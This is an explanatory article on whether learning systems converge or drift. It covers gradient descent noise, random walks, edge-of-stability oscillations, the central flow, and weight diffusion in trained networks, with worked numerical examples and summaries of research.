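# Drift and convergence in learning systems: when behaviour settles and when it wanders

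## Background: fixed points, cycles, divergence and random walks

A learning system repeatedly revises itself using data. The usual example is a neural network in training, where every step slightly changes a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A player who adjusts a strategy after each round of a game is also a learning system, as is a credit model that a bank refits every year on the customers it accepted. A learning system converges if the revisions die away, and drifts if they keep changing it for as long as it runs.

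The difference matters because people test a system at one date and rely on it later. The test result still applies only if the behaviour has stayed the same since then or has changed predictably. Most of the mathematics for this question is older than machine learning. It comes from the theory of dynamical systems, which studies what happens when one rule is applied repeatedly, and from the theory of random walks.

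### States and update rules

The state of a learning system is whatever its updates change, such as the weights of a network, a player's strategy, a distribution of data, or the text in a language model's context. The update rule turns the current state into the next one. If x(t) is the state after t steps and F is the rule, then x(t+1) = F(x(t)), though each step often involves some randomness.

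In most of machine learning the update rule comes from a loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on its training data. The gradient of the loss gives, for every weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent, the simplest training method, moves each weight against its gradient:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Computing the gradient over all the data takes a lot of computation, so in practice each step uses a small random sample, called a minibatch. This method is called stochastic gradient descent. The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but any single one is off by a random amount, referred to below as noise.

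### One weight on a parabola

A single weight x is enough to show most of what can happen. Let the loss be ½λx², a parabola with its bottom at zero. The number λ is the curvature: the larger it is, the steeper the sides. The gradient is λx, the minibatch adds a random error with mean zero and variance σ², and the update becomes

x(t+1) = (1 − ηλ)x(t) − η·noise

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from the same equation in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, a study of how to train image generators.

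Without the noise, each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ, so x(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t x(0). Zero is a fixed point, a state that the update rule leaves unchanged, because the gradient vanishes there. The fixed point is stable if the weight returns to zero after a small push. This happens when ηλ lies between 0 and 2, because the multiplier then lies between −1 and 1. The term −ηλx is then the restoring force.

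With η = 0.1 and λ = 1, the multiplier is 0.9, and a weight that starts at 1 moves to 0.9, 0.81, 0.73 and so on. Raising λ to 15 makes the multiplier −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom but lands closer to it: 1, −0.5, 0.25. With λ = 25 the multiplier is −1.5, and each overshoot is larger than the last: 1, −1.5, 2.25, −3.4, and past 3,000 in twenty steps. The weight diverges, meaning that it moves away from the bottom without limit. The boundary between convergence and divergence is at ηλ = 2, here λ = 20, where the weight alternates between 1 and −1 forever.

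Near a minimum, a network with many weights behaves roughly like many separate copies of this example, one for each of a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. Each direction has its own curvature. If the curvature in any direction exceeds 2/η, the parabola version diverges, so the largest curvature, called the sharpness, sets the limit. Real networks regularly reach this limit and keep training, as *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025) shows, because their loss is not a parabola.

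### Cycles and chaos

On a parabola the endless hopping between 1 and −1 is a knife-edge case, and any change in η destroys it. On other losses lasting cycles are ordinary. Chen, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2023), in *From Stability to Chaos*, worked out one family completely. For certain simple models, among them a two-layer network with quadratic activations and orthogonal training data, noiseless gradient descent reduces to a single number z that follows the rule

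z(t+1) = z(t) · [(z(t) + a)(z(t) − 2) + 1]

where a plays the part of the learning rate. Zero is again a fixed point. Close to it each step multiplies z by about 1 − 2a, so it is stable for a below 1, and up to a = 1 almost every start between −a and 2 ends there. The approach is steady while a is at most 2√2 − 2, about 0.83. Above that value z jumps away from zero now and then on its way in.

Just above a = 1, the fixed point still exists, but the system no longer settles on it from nearby states. At a = 1.1, a system that starts at 0.1 ends up alternating between about 0.27 and −0.37. A small push off this cycle dies out, as it would at a stable fixed point. Such a cycle is an attractor, meaning a state, cycle or bounded region that the system approaches from many starting points.

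For still larger a, up to 2, the rule is chaotic in the sense of Li and Yorke. It has cycles of every length and an uncountable set of starting points whose paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. When a = 2, for example, the rule is z³ − 3z. If z is written as 2cos θ, the next value is 2cos 3θ, so each step triples the angle and any error in it. Two runs whose angles differ by a billionth are unrelated after about twenty steps, although the rule has no randomness. The Lyapunov exponent, which measures the average rate at which nearby paths separate on a logarithmic scale, is ln 3 here, or about 1.1 per step. A positive exponent for a bounded path is the usual sign of chaos. Chaos in the sense of Li and Yorke is a weaker property, since it can coexist with a stable cycle that attracts almost every starting point. Above a = 2, the path from almost every starting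 point diverges.

Similar sequences occur in other learners. *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) follows a standard classifier as the learning rate rises, and reports cycles that double in length until chaos sets in. At a learning rate of 35, two starting points of different scale led to different cycles, one of two steps and one of eight, so the long-run behaviour can depend on where training began. *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020) finds the same doubling on losses with many small dips. Chaos begins inside each dip, at learning rates too small to carry the weight out of it. An observer who saw only the weight's movements could easily mistake them for noise. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) credits Van den Doel and Ascher with finding positive Lyapunov exponents, a sign of chaos, in several variants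 of steepest descent as early as 2012.

### Noise: a settled cloud or a random walk

Now put the noise back into the one-weight example, with λ positive and ηλ below 2. The weight can no longer rest at zero, because the next minibatch knocks it off again. What settles is the spread. Let V be the variance of x over many runs. One step multiplies the existing variance by (1 − ηλ)² and adds η²σ² of fresh noise, so V stops changing when

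V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²σ²

Since 1 − (1 − ηλ)² equals ηλ(2 − ηλ), the solution is

V = ησ² / (λ(2 − ηλ))

With η = 0.1, σ = 1 and λ = 1, this comes to 0.053, so the weight is typically 0.23 from the bottom. The weight never stops moving, but the positions it visits follow a fixed distribution around the fixed point, called the stationary distribution.

Smaller steps shrink the cloud, but longer training alone does not. Hu and colleagues solve the case of a learning rate that falls as η/(2 + tηλ). The variance then falls roughly as 1/t, and with the numbers above it is about 0.0001 after 10,000 steps. Smaller steps also slow progress wherever the weights still have a long way to go.

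If the loss is not a parabola, the centre of the cloud generally misses the minimum. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent and Markov Chains* (2017) shows that the distance is proportional to the learning rate when that rate is small. Minibatches also differ in curvature, not only in slope. In *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026) give the curvature a variance Γ from batch to batch, and the settled variance becomes ησ²/(λ(2 − ηλ) − ηΓ). In the example, Γ = 10 doubles the settled variance to 0.11. With Γ = 20 no settled variance exists and the spread grows exponentially, even though λ = 1 is far below its limit of 20.

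The noise can also be stronger in some directions than in others. Ignashin and colleagues started 50 training runs of a language model with 6.6 million weights from the same point and measured the spread of the runs along the 20 sharpest directions. As the formula predicts, the spread levelled off at a value proportional to the learning rate. But that value hardly depended on the curvature λ, whereas the formula with a fixed σ² predicts that it falls as λ rises. They attribute this to minibatch noise being stronger in sharper directions, which roughly cancels the effect of λ.

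If λ is zero, the multiplier is 1, so old noise never decays and the position follows a random walk. The variance grows by η²σ² = 0.01 at every step, reaching 1 after 100 steps and 100 after 10,000, when the typical distance from the start is 10. The average position over many runs does not move, but the variance grows without limit, so there is no stationary distribution. Large networks have many nearly flat directions, where λ is close to zero.

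### Slow settling and wandering

A short record may not distinguish weights that will eventually settle into a cloud from weights on a random walk. If λ = 0.001, the multiplier is 0.9999, and a displacement takes about 1/(ηλ) = 10,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its size. The variance eventually settles at 50, but for a weight that starts at the minimum it is 9.1 after 1,000 steps, compared with 10 for a pure random walk. Detecting that gap at twice its sampling error would take more than 800 independent runs, and people who train large models usually have one. After 10,000 steps the variances are 43 and 100, and about a dozen runs would be enough. In general, the variance grows in proportion to the number of steps n, as in a random walk, for as long as ηλn is far below 1, a condition that Ignashin and colleagues also give.

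The standard measure here is the mean squared displacement, the average squared distance between the state now and the state k steps earlier. Biologists use it to study moving particles. *CPB-3 and CGH-1 localize to motile particles within dendrites in C. elegans*, a study of nerve cells in a worm, classifies particle tracks as free, directed or confined motion by the shape of the curve of mean squared displacement against k. For the one weight in a settled cloud, the mean squared displacement is 2V(1 − (1 − ηλ)^k), which levels off at 2V. In a random walk it is η²σ²k, which grows linearly with k. If the weight also moves a fixed distance v in the same direction at each step, this adds v²k², which exceeds the other terms when k is large. The table gives the values for η = 0.1 and σ = 1, with v = 0.01 in the last column.

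| Gap k in steps | λ = 1, settled | λ = 0.001, settled | λ = 0, random walk | λ = 0, with directed drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.105 | 0.995 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 10 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 0.105 | 63 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 100,000 | 0.105 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,001,000 |

At a gap of one step the four systems are practically the same, because a single step is nearly all noise. (The 9.5 differs from the 9.1 above because it belongs to a run that settled long ago, not to one that has just left the bottom.)

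*Comparing Dynamics* (2018) applied this measure to the weights of networks in training, alongside physical systems such as glasses, and concluded that diffusion explains much of late training. A newer measurement falls between the columns of the table. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed one layer of a model with 1.5 billion weights through training at a constant learning rate η. If the steps had been independent, D steps would have moved a weight a distance of about η√D. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the actual distance was 0.65 times that early in training and 0.30 times that late in training, so the squared distance was 42% and then 9% of that expected from a free random walk. Successive steps partly cancelled, and more so as training went on, a motion Wilam calls a confined walk. The estimate η√D is approximate because it assumes that the optimiser moves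 each weight by about η per step, but the fall from early to late does not depend on that assumption.

Another check needs no long gaps. Yaida (2018) proved in *Fluctuation-Dissipation Relations for Stochastic Gradient Descent* that in any stationary state, the average of the weights times their gradient equals η/2 times the average squared minibatch gradient. For λ = 1, both sides are 0.053. For the random walk, they are 0 and 0.05. For λ = 0.001, after 1,000 steps from the bottom, they are 0.009 and 0.05, so the check correctly shows that the system has not settled, but it doesn't show whether it ever will. Yaida also points out that passing the check does not prove that a system has settled.

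### Weights, behaviour and score

A model with one weight has only one quantity to track, but in a real model we need to distinguish the weights, the behaviour (the model's output for a given input) and the score (an average of that behaviour on some test, or the loss). Many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, and many behaviours get the same score, so a steady score is weak evidence that the weights or the behaviour have settled.

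The parabola already has this property. The noise raises the average loss above its minimum by ½λV = ησ²/(2(2 − ηλ)), which barely depends on λ when ηλ is small. Reducing λ from 1 to 0.001 changes the extra loss only from 0.026 to 0.025, but it raises the variance of the weight from 0.053 to 50. *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021) reports that trained image networks likewise keep moving through weight space after their performance has converged.

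Wilam's code model shows the separation inside a language model. On tokens that Python's grammar forces, such as the colon that ends the first line of a loop, the model's loss reached its floor within the first 4% of training. Yet for all 169 constructs in the study, the set of neurons that responded most to the construct was still changing at the last checkpoint. At the end of training, Wilam removed the neurons that had been in the set at the 4% mark, and the damage was statistically indistinguishable from that of removing a random set. However, the loss readings cover only 16 of the constructs. Wilam's own tests also show that the study would have missed a gradual settling that began after about 500 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens, which is the λ = 0.001 problem again.

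Weights can even diverge while behaviour hardly changes. Yaida mentions classifiers trained on the usual cross-entropy loss with nothing to limit the weights, which then grow forever at a slowing rate and make the model's outputs more confident. Behaviour can also vary while the weights stay fixed. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, repeatedly sent identical prompts to a local copy of llama3.1-8b, with its weights frozen and random sampling turned off. The number of distinct answers was still about 9% of the number of runs. For gpt-4o-mini, which Nicholson reached through OpenAI's service, it was 24%. These figures count any change of wording, so they overstate changes of meaning.

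The steadiest weights are not always the best. Hu and colleagues separately measured the variability of the weights, the loss and the image quality. Combining a falling learning rate with a running average of past weights gave the least variability but also hindered further improvement. They preferred a method that keeps taking large steps and averages the weights over an increasingly long stretch of their path.

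### Two meanings of "drift"

In probability theory, drift is the change in the average value of a random process. A random walk with λ = 0 has no drift in this sense, however far it strays. Engineers use the word for almost any slow change, in one direction or several. Machine learning researchers use "concept drift" in a similarly broad sense. *Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) defines it as any difference between the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers at one time and at the next, with no mention of direction. Geneticists call random changes in gene frequencies genetic drift, which is nearly the opposite of the probabilist's usage. Neuroscientists speak of representational drift when different neurons come to carry a representation while behaviour stays the same. Nicholson stretches the term furthest by applying it to differences between repeated runs of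 one prompt, which can occur even when nothing has changed over time.

The confusion also affects people who monitor deployed systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, lists detecting drift among the field's difficulties and describes the field's common terminology as nascent.

Here, "drift" on its own means any lasting change. "Directed drift" means lasting movement whose steps share a direction. "Random wandering", or diffusion, means movement by noisy steps with no common direction and no restoring force. Variation between repeated runs of an unchanged system counts as noise.

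## Gradient descent without noise: training at the limit of stability

Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step, so the gradient is exact and the same starting weights lead to the same path, apart from rounding errors. On a parabola, it either settles at the bottom or diverges. But when it trains a neural network, the weights usually keep bouncing from side to side for most of training, and the loss jumps up and down as it falls.

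### Sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness of many networks during training. In their first example, they trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first used a learning rate of 2/600, which puts the stability limit 2/η at 600, a value the sharpness never reached. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose throughout training, a tendency they call progressive sharpening.

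They then trained the same network at η = 0.01, where the limit is 200. The sharpness climbed to 200, and the weights began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, swinging further at each step. About 215 steps later the loss spiked. It then came down again, whereas on a parabola it would have diverged. For the rest of training the loss often rose from one step to the next but fell over longer stretches, while the sharpness hovered at 200 or just above. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

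The same behaviour appeared in eleven network designs trained on the same images, each with two loss functions, and in a Transformer trained on English text and standard image networks trained on all of CIFAR-10. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy loss, the sharpness usually dropped at the end of training, as the classifier's predictions became more confident. Momentum carries part of each step over into the next. Its most common form raises the stability limit, and the sharpness then levelled off at the higher limit.

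One experiment shows that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness had settled near 200, then cut η to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped near 300. Large language models show a similar pattern. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) estimated the sharpness of saved checkpoints from the training of Apertus 8B and SmolLM 3B. The sharpness was flat while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the developers lowered it. Those models were trained on minibatches, so 2/η need not be their exact limit.

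A small enough learning rate would keep the sharpness below the stability limit, but training would take many more steps. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network, a standard image classifier, with almost infinitely small steps, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay below the limit throughout, η would have to be under 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At η = 0.16, where the limit is only 12.5, training took 329 steps.

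Adversarial training, in which the network learns from inputs that an algorithm has altered to mislead it, is one exception. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) reports that the sharpness rises at first, then oscillates with a falling trend.

### How an oscillation lowers the sharpness

With η = 0.02, the limit is 100. At a sharpness of λ = 105, the multiplier 1 − ηλ is −1.1, so an oscillation along the sharpest direction switches sides and grows by 10% at each step. At a sharpness of 99, the multiplier is −0.98, so the oscillation still switches sides but shrinks by 2% at each step.

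On a quadratic loss, the curvature is the same everywhere, so an oscillation that has started to grow keeps growing. A network's loss has different curvature in different places, so the weights can move to a flatter region. This alone does not explain why they do so just when the oscillation could make training diverge.

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, found the answer in a term that the parabola leaves out. Suppose the weights are displaced by a distance x from the centre of the oscillation, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

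gradient at the centre + xSu + ½x²∇S

where S is the sharpness at the centre and ∇S is its gradient, which points towards sharper regions. The term xSu produces the oscillation. It changes sign whenever x does, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The last term contains x², which is positive on both sides of the valley, so it never cancels. Because gradient descent moves against the gradient, every step on the loss includes a small step towards lower sharpness, of size ½ηx² times ∇S. An oscillation ten times larger pushes a hundred times harder.

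A loss with only two weights is enough to show the result:

L = ½yx² − 5y

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, discusses a loss of this form. It describes a valley that runs along y, with its floor at x = 0. The loss falls as y grows, so training moves that way. But y is also the curvature across the valley, so the walls get steeper as training advances. With η = 0.02 the updates are

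x(t+1) = (1 − 0.02y(t)) · x(t)

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.1 − 0.01x(t)²

The 0.1 term represents progressive sharpening, and the −0.01x² term represents the effect of the oscillation. The table shows a run that starts at the limit of stability with x = 0.1.

| Step | Curvature y | Multiplier of x | Size of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | −1.00 | 0.1 |
| 51 | 105.0 | −1.10 | 1.2 |
| 61 | 105.6 | −1.11 | 3.2 |
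| 76 | 99.3 | −0.99 | 10.5 |
| 89 | 93.2 | −0.86 | 2.8 |
| 160 | 100.0 | −1.00 | 0.01 |

For the first 50 steps the oscillation is too small to matter, and the curvature climbs by about 0.1 a step. Once x exceeds √10, about 3.2, the push towards flatter ground is stronger than the sharpening, and y begins to fall. The oscillation keeps growing until y drops below the limit of 100. It is largest at that point, so it pushes y well below the limit. The curvature can start climbing again only after the oscillation has shrunk.

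These are the simplified equations of Damian and colleagues with numbers filled in. A change of variables turns their smoothed version into the Lotka–Volterra model of predators and prey, with sharpness as the prey and the oscillation as the predator. High sharpness makes the oscillation grow, and a large oscillation then reduces the sharpness. In the smoothed version, the cycles repeat forever at the same size. Berthier adds two terms to bring the example closer to a real network. A cubic term in x makes the cycles gradually shrink, and a slight slope across the valley keeps x from resting at zero. Without that slope, a run that starts at exactly x = 0 never oscillates, and its curvature climbs past 100 without limit.

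Self-stabilisation therefore acts as a restoring force on the sharpness, but nothing pulls the weights back to a particular place. In a real network, the weights also keep moving along the many directions that leave the sharpness unchanged, which is how the loss continues to fall. Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to a path that reduces the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof assumes that progressive sharpening continues and that only one direction has reached the limit.

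### The central flow

In practice several directions often reach the limit together. Their oscillations then affect one another, and the motion is often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues therefore stopped trying to predict each bounce. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* they derived an equation for the average path, which they call the central flow. With one direction at the limit it is

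dw/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S)

Here w is the averaged position of the weights, one unit of time is one training step, and σ² is the average of x². Without the last term, the equation would describe gradient flow, the smooth path that gradient descent follows when its steps are extremely small.

The equation needs a value for σ², and they find it without following the oscillation at all. Since the sharpness is observed to stay near 2/η, they choose the one value that keeps it exactly there:

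σ² = −2(∇L · ∇S) / |∇S|²

The two-weight valley provides a quick check of the formula. On the valley floor, the loss falls by 5 for each unit increase in y and the sharpness equals y, so the formula gives σ² = 10. In the table, y returns to 100 after about 160 steps, so the increments 0.1 − 0.01x² must sum to about zero over the cycle. This requires x² to average about 10, which matches the formula's result even though the formula doesn't use the shape of the cycle.

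When several directions are at the limit, a covariance matrix replaces σ². The central flow can then keep several curvatures at 2/η at once, and stop constraining one that starts to fall. Geometrically, the flow follows the downhill direction of the loss, but removes any part of that movement that would push the sharpness above the limit.

To test the central flow, they ran it alongside gradient descent from the same starting weights. They used three kinds of image network on part of CIFAR-10 and three kinds of sequence model on an artificial sorting task, each with two loss functions. In one run, with a Vision Transformer at η = 0.01, the first direction reached the limit around step 2,900 and the second around step 3,600. The central flow stayed close to gradient descent's actual weights throughout, while gradient flow moved steadily further away. Later in the run, with three directions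 at the limit, the central flow correctly predicted the average size of the oscillation in each, even though the individual bounces looked erratic. It also predicted the smoothed training loss.

This explains the odd behaviour of the loss. The loss provably never rises along the central flow, but the actual weights bounce between the valley walls, where the loss is higher. When one direction is at the limit of stability, the excess averages about σ²/η. The training curve is the sum of the smooth decline along the central flow and this fluctuating excess.

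The central flow approximation becomes less accurate as the learning rate grows. It often fails in networks with abrupt components such as ReLU, an activation function with a corner at zero, and large spikes in training can also make it inaccurate. It is generally less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error. At very large learning rates, real runs sometimes diverge partway through training, which the central flow never does. It also requires so much computation that the tests used only small networks and small datasets.

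### From single bounces to the average path

Several papers from 2026 describe the motion that the central flow averages out. Berthier describes the loss as a steep valley with a gentle slope along its floor, where a small number ε measures the strength of the slope relative to the walls. The motion then has three separate timescales: the weights switch sides of the valley at every step, the sharpness rises and falls in a cycle on the order of 1/√ε steps, and progress along the valley takes on the order of 1/ε steps. If ε is 0.0001, these are roughly 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks, the path approaches the central flow. Berthier derives these results with a standard technique that does not bound the error, and calls them conjectures with strong supporting evidence.

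*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) keeps the middle timescale. Its model tracks the centre, direction and size of the oscillation separately. The size grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to S − 2/η. Because the size takes time to respond, the sharpness overshoots the limit and then swings around it with decreasing amplitude, as it does in real training. In the central flow, by contrast, the sharpness stops rising as soon as it reaches 2/η. In six tests on small image networks, Edge Flow reproduced the overshoot, though not always the exact timing of the swings.

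Marion also used the model to study the loss spikes that appear when a run first reaches the limit. In a small network, moving the centre in finer steps removed the spikes but not the self-stabilisation, so the spikes seem to come from taking a sharp turn in steps that are too large. At η = 0.4, ordinary gradient descent diverged within a handful of steps, while the version that replaced each step with four smaller ones trained stably. That version also diverged at around η = 0.5, so self-stabilisation can fail if the steps are large enough.

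An earlier model, Rod Flow, treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a rod. In Marion's test, it missed the start of the edge of stability, and its sharpness drifted upwards past the limit. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) corrects the error and shows that averaging Rod Flow over the cycles gives the central flow. It also derives both kinds of equation for Adam and AdamW, optimisers widely used for language models.

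Their derivation starts from a function that Litman introduced in *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026). For two positions w and w′ it is

L(w) + L(w′) − |w − w′|² / (2η)

The gradient of this function is zero only when w and w′ are the same fixed point of gradient descent, or when they are two points that the weights alternate between in a cycle. The gradient of the plain loss is zero only at the fixed points, so the plain loss is a poor guide to a system that keeps oscillating.

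### Optimisers with other measures of distance

Ordinary gradient descent measures the length of a step by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes in the weights. Some optimisers use other measures. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, up or down. Spectral descent, the basis of the optimiser Muon, treats a layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the update across that matrix's main directions.

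Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, asked whether such methods have a stability limit too. They defined a generalised sharpness, the largest curvature over all steps of length one, where each method uses its own measure of length. In small image networks and a Transformer trained on Shakespeare's text, this quantity rose to 2/η and then hovered there or slightly above. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the ordinary sharpness stayed far below 2/η, so anyone tracking it alone would have concluded that training was well inside the stable region. For some of these methods, the exact generalised sharpness is too hard to compute, and the search used to estimate it can underestimate it.

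The theory is weaker for these optimisers than for ordinary gradient descent. On a parabola-shaped loss, Islamov and colleagues proved convergence from every start when the generalised sharpness is below 2/η, but above it they proved divergence only for starts on one line. When they switched a network at the edge of stability to its local quadratic approximation, the run diverged, which suggested that divergence above 2/η might be more general. *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability* (2026) shows that this does not hold for all these methods, because whole regions of starting points above the limit can converge while others diverge.

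### What still lacks a proof

Researchers understand fairly well why the sharpness stops rising at 2/η, but the largest gap is in explaining progressive sharpening, its rise towards that value. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) credits Li and colleagues with a proof of progressive sharpening for two-layer linear networks, which have no activation functions. *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data* (2026) proves that in a very small classifier with a ReLU, the sharpness rises at every step from suitable starting weights until it has passed 2/η. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) still lists a quantitative explanation for realistic networks as an open problem.

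The analysis of several directions at the limit also relies on approximate derivations and experiments. Nobody has yet established general conditions under which a real network follows the central flow, and Marion leaves a rigorous error bound for Edge Flow to future work. These gaps matter most at large learning rates, where the approximations are worst and training is most likely to actually diverge.

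### Jagged without being random

A loss curve from full-batch training can look just like one from noisy training. The network's outputs fluctuate too. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, the output for a single test image fluctuated during training but changed smoothly along the central flow. A checkpoint therefore reflects both the slow progress of training and the state of the oscillation at that step. Averaging the weights over many steps removes most of the oscillation's effect.

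The order of the movements gives one clue to their cause. In the two-weight valley, x is 10.5 at step 76, −10.4 at step 77 and 10.0 at step 78, so it changes by about 21 in one step but by only 0.5 over two. In a random walk, the mean squared displacement over two steps would be twice that over one. The alternation is not conclusive, because minibatch noise also produces it in a direction whose multiplier is close to −1.

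Repeating the run from the same weights is a better test. Without noise, the second curve should match the first exactly. Even this test can fail when several directions are at the limit of stability, because chaotic motion can amplify a rounding error until the two runs oscillate differently. It is then more useful to compare the runs' averages and the typical size of their oscillations, which the central flow can often predict even when the individual oscillations are unpredictable.

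## Trained image networks whose weights keep moving

Most networks train on minibatches, and the noise keeps their weights moving long after performance has stopped improving. In *Rethinking the limiting dynamics of SGD*, an early version of *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (mentioned above), Kunin and colleagues (2021) measured this motion in five standard image classifiers. The networks had already finished training on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs. The team trained each one for ten more epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded the length of every step and the distance from the starting weights.

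Performance had converged before the extra training began, but the weights kept moving in steps of nearly constant length. Their squared distance from the start grew as k^c, where k is the number of steps and c is a constant.

A random walk has an exponent c of 1, and movement in a straight line at constant speed has c = 2. An exponent between 1 and 2 means steps tend to reinforce one another, and an exponent below 1 means they partly cancel. When the number of steps increases tenfold, the squared distance grows about 20-fold if c is 1.3 but only about 5-fold if c is 0.7. Physicists call growth with any exponent other than 1 anomalous diffusion, and the image networks showed it. The fitted exponent rose when the fit covered a longer path, so it isn't a fixed property of a network.

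The exponent also depends on the stage of training. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) measured it from many starting points along the same training runs and found that it was above 1 early on and below 1 later. This happened in image networks of different depths, with and without the shortcut connections that let signals skip layers, and with batches of 128 and 1,024 images.

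### Why a constant learning rate leaves permanent motion

Each training example contributes its own gradient. At a minimum of the full loss, these gradients cancel over the whole dataset, but they rarely cancel within a minibatch. Suppose a single weight w predicts a number y that is 0 in half of the examples and 2 in the other half, with loss ½(w − y)². The best value of w is 1. With one example per step and a learning rate of η = 0.1, a weight at 1 moves to 0.9 or 1.1, and it never settles. Larger minibatches reduce the variance of the gradient noise in proportion to their size, but they don't remove the noise unless they contain the whole dataset.

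If the correct answer were 1 in every example, however, all the pulls would vanish at w = 1 and the weight could stop there, even at a constant learning rate. A network that fits every training example exactly could also stop. Ordinary image classifiers do not reach this state, because their cross-entropy loss never quite reaches zero. Most also train with weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero and must be balanced by the pull from the data.

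A shrinking learning rate can bring the weights to rest. In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published two conditions on how fast it should shrink:

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … = ∞

η₁² + η₂² + η₃² + … is finite

The first condition lets the weights travel any distance to the minimum. The second limits the total noise, since each step adds variance in proportion to η². A constant learning rate fails the second condition, while one that halves at every step fails the first because the weights may stop before reaching the minimum. A rate proportional to 1/t satisfies both.

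In the one-weight example with σ = 1, a learning rate of 1/(10 + t) starts at 0.1 and falls towards zero. If the curvature λ is 1, the initial displacement shrinks to 9/(9 + t) of its size after t steps, and the noise dies away too. If λ is zero, the noise adds a total variance of only 0.105 over an infinitely long run, about as much as ten steps at the constant rate would add, so the weight stops, typically 0.32 from where it began. With λ = 0.001, a million steps remove only about 1% of the initial displacement. The conditions guarantee that this weight eventually reaches the bottom, but in any realistic run it practically stops moving while still far away. Developers usually lower the learning rate to nearly zero over a fixed number of steps and then freeze the weights wherever they are.

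Another remedy is to keep taking large steps and use the average of the weights over many of them. David Ruppert and Boris Polyak proposed this independently around 1990. For a weight in a settled cloud, the average over N steps has a variance of about

σ² / (λ²N)

once N is much larger than 1/(ηλ). With λ = 1 and N = 10,000 the average is typically 0.01 from the centre, compared with 0.23 for a single position at η = 0.1. The learning rate has dropped out of the formula. Larger steps make the cloud wider, but they also make the weight forget its earlier positions sooner, and the two effects cancel.

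Averaging reduces the variance of a random walk much less. With λ = 0, the average position over the first N steps still has a third of the variance of the final position. After 10,000 steps in the same example, the variances are 33 and 100. So averaging removes most of the noise in curved directions but leaves much of the wandering in flat ones.

### Confined directions and nearly flat ones

The usual physical picture of minibatch training is Brownian motion: a particle in a fixed bowl, struck at random from outside. Ignashin and colleagues argue that the bowl itself changes at each step, because each minibatch has its own loss, with its own slope and curvature. With d for the variance of the minibatch slope at the minimum (σ² in the background section) and Γ again for the variance of the minibatch curvature, their settled variance is

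ηd / (λ(2 − ηλ) − ηΓ)

whereas the Brownian model gives

ηd / (2λ − ηΓ)

The difference is the term ηλ² in the denominator. The Brownian model omits this term because it treats each step as a succession of infinitely small steps, which cannot overshoot. The variance settles only if the denominator is positive. Therefore, when ηΓ lies between 2λ − ηλ² and 2λ, the Brownian model predicts that the variance settles, but it actually grows without limit.

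For example, with η = 0.1, λ = 10, d = 1 and Γ = 150, the Brownian model predicts a settled variance of 0.02. In the actual update, a minibatch with curvature h multiplies the displacement by 1 − 0.1h. This multiplier averages zero, but h has a standard deviation of about 12, so the multiplier's square averages 1.5. The variance therefore grows by half at every step.

Most runs still stay near the minimum. If the curvatures follow a bell curve, as in Ignashin and colleagues' example, a displacement typically shrinks by about a third at each step before the slope noise adds to it. The variance grows because of rare runs where several large multipliers occur in a row, which produces very long excursions.

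The experiment with a language model of 6.6 million weights, described above, partly supports the corrected formula. Along the 20 sharpest directions, the two formulas agreed within 3% at η = 0.001. At η = 0.01, the Brownian formula underestimated the settled variance by about 23%, while the corrected one was within the measurement error. But all the variances settled, so the experiment did not test the prediction of unlimited growth.

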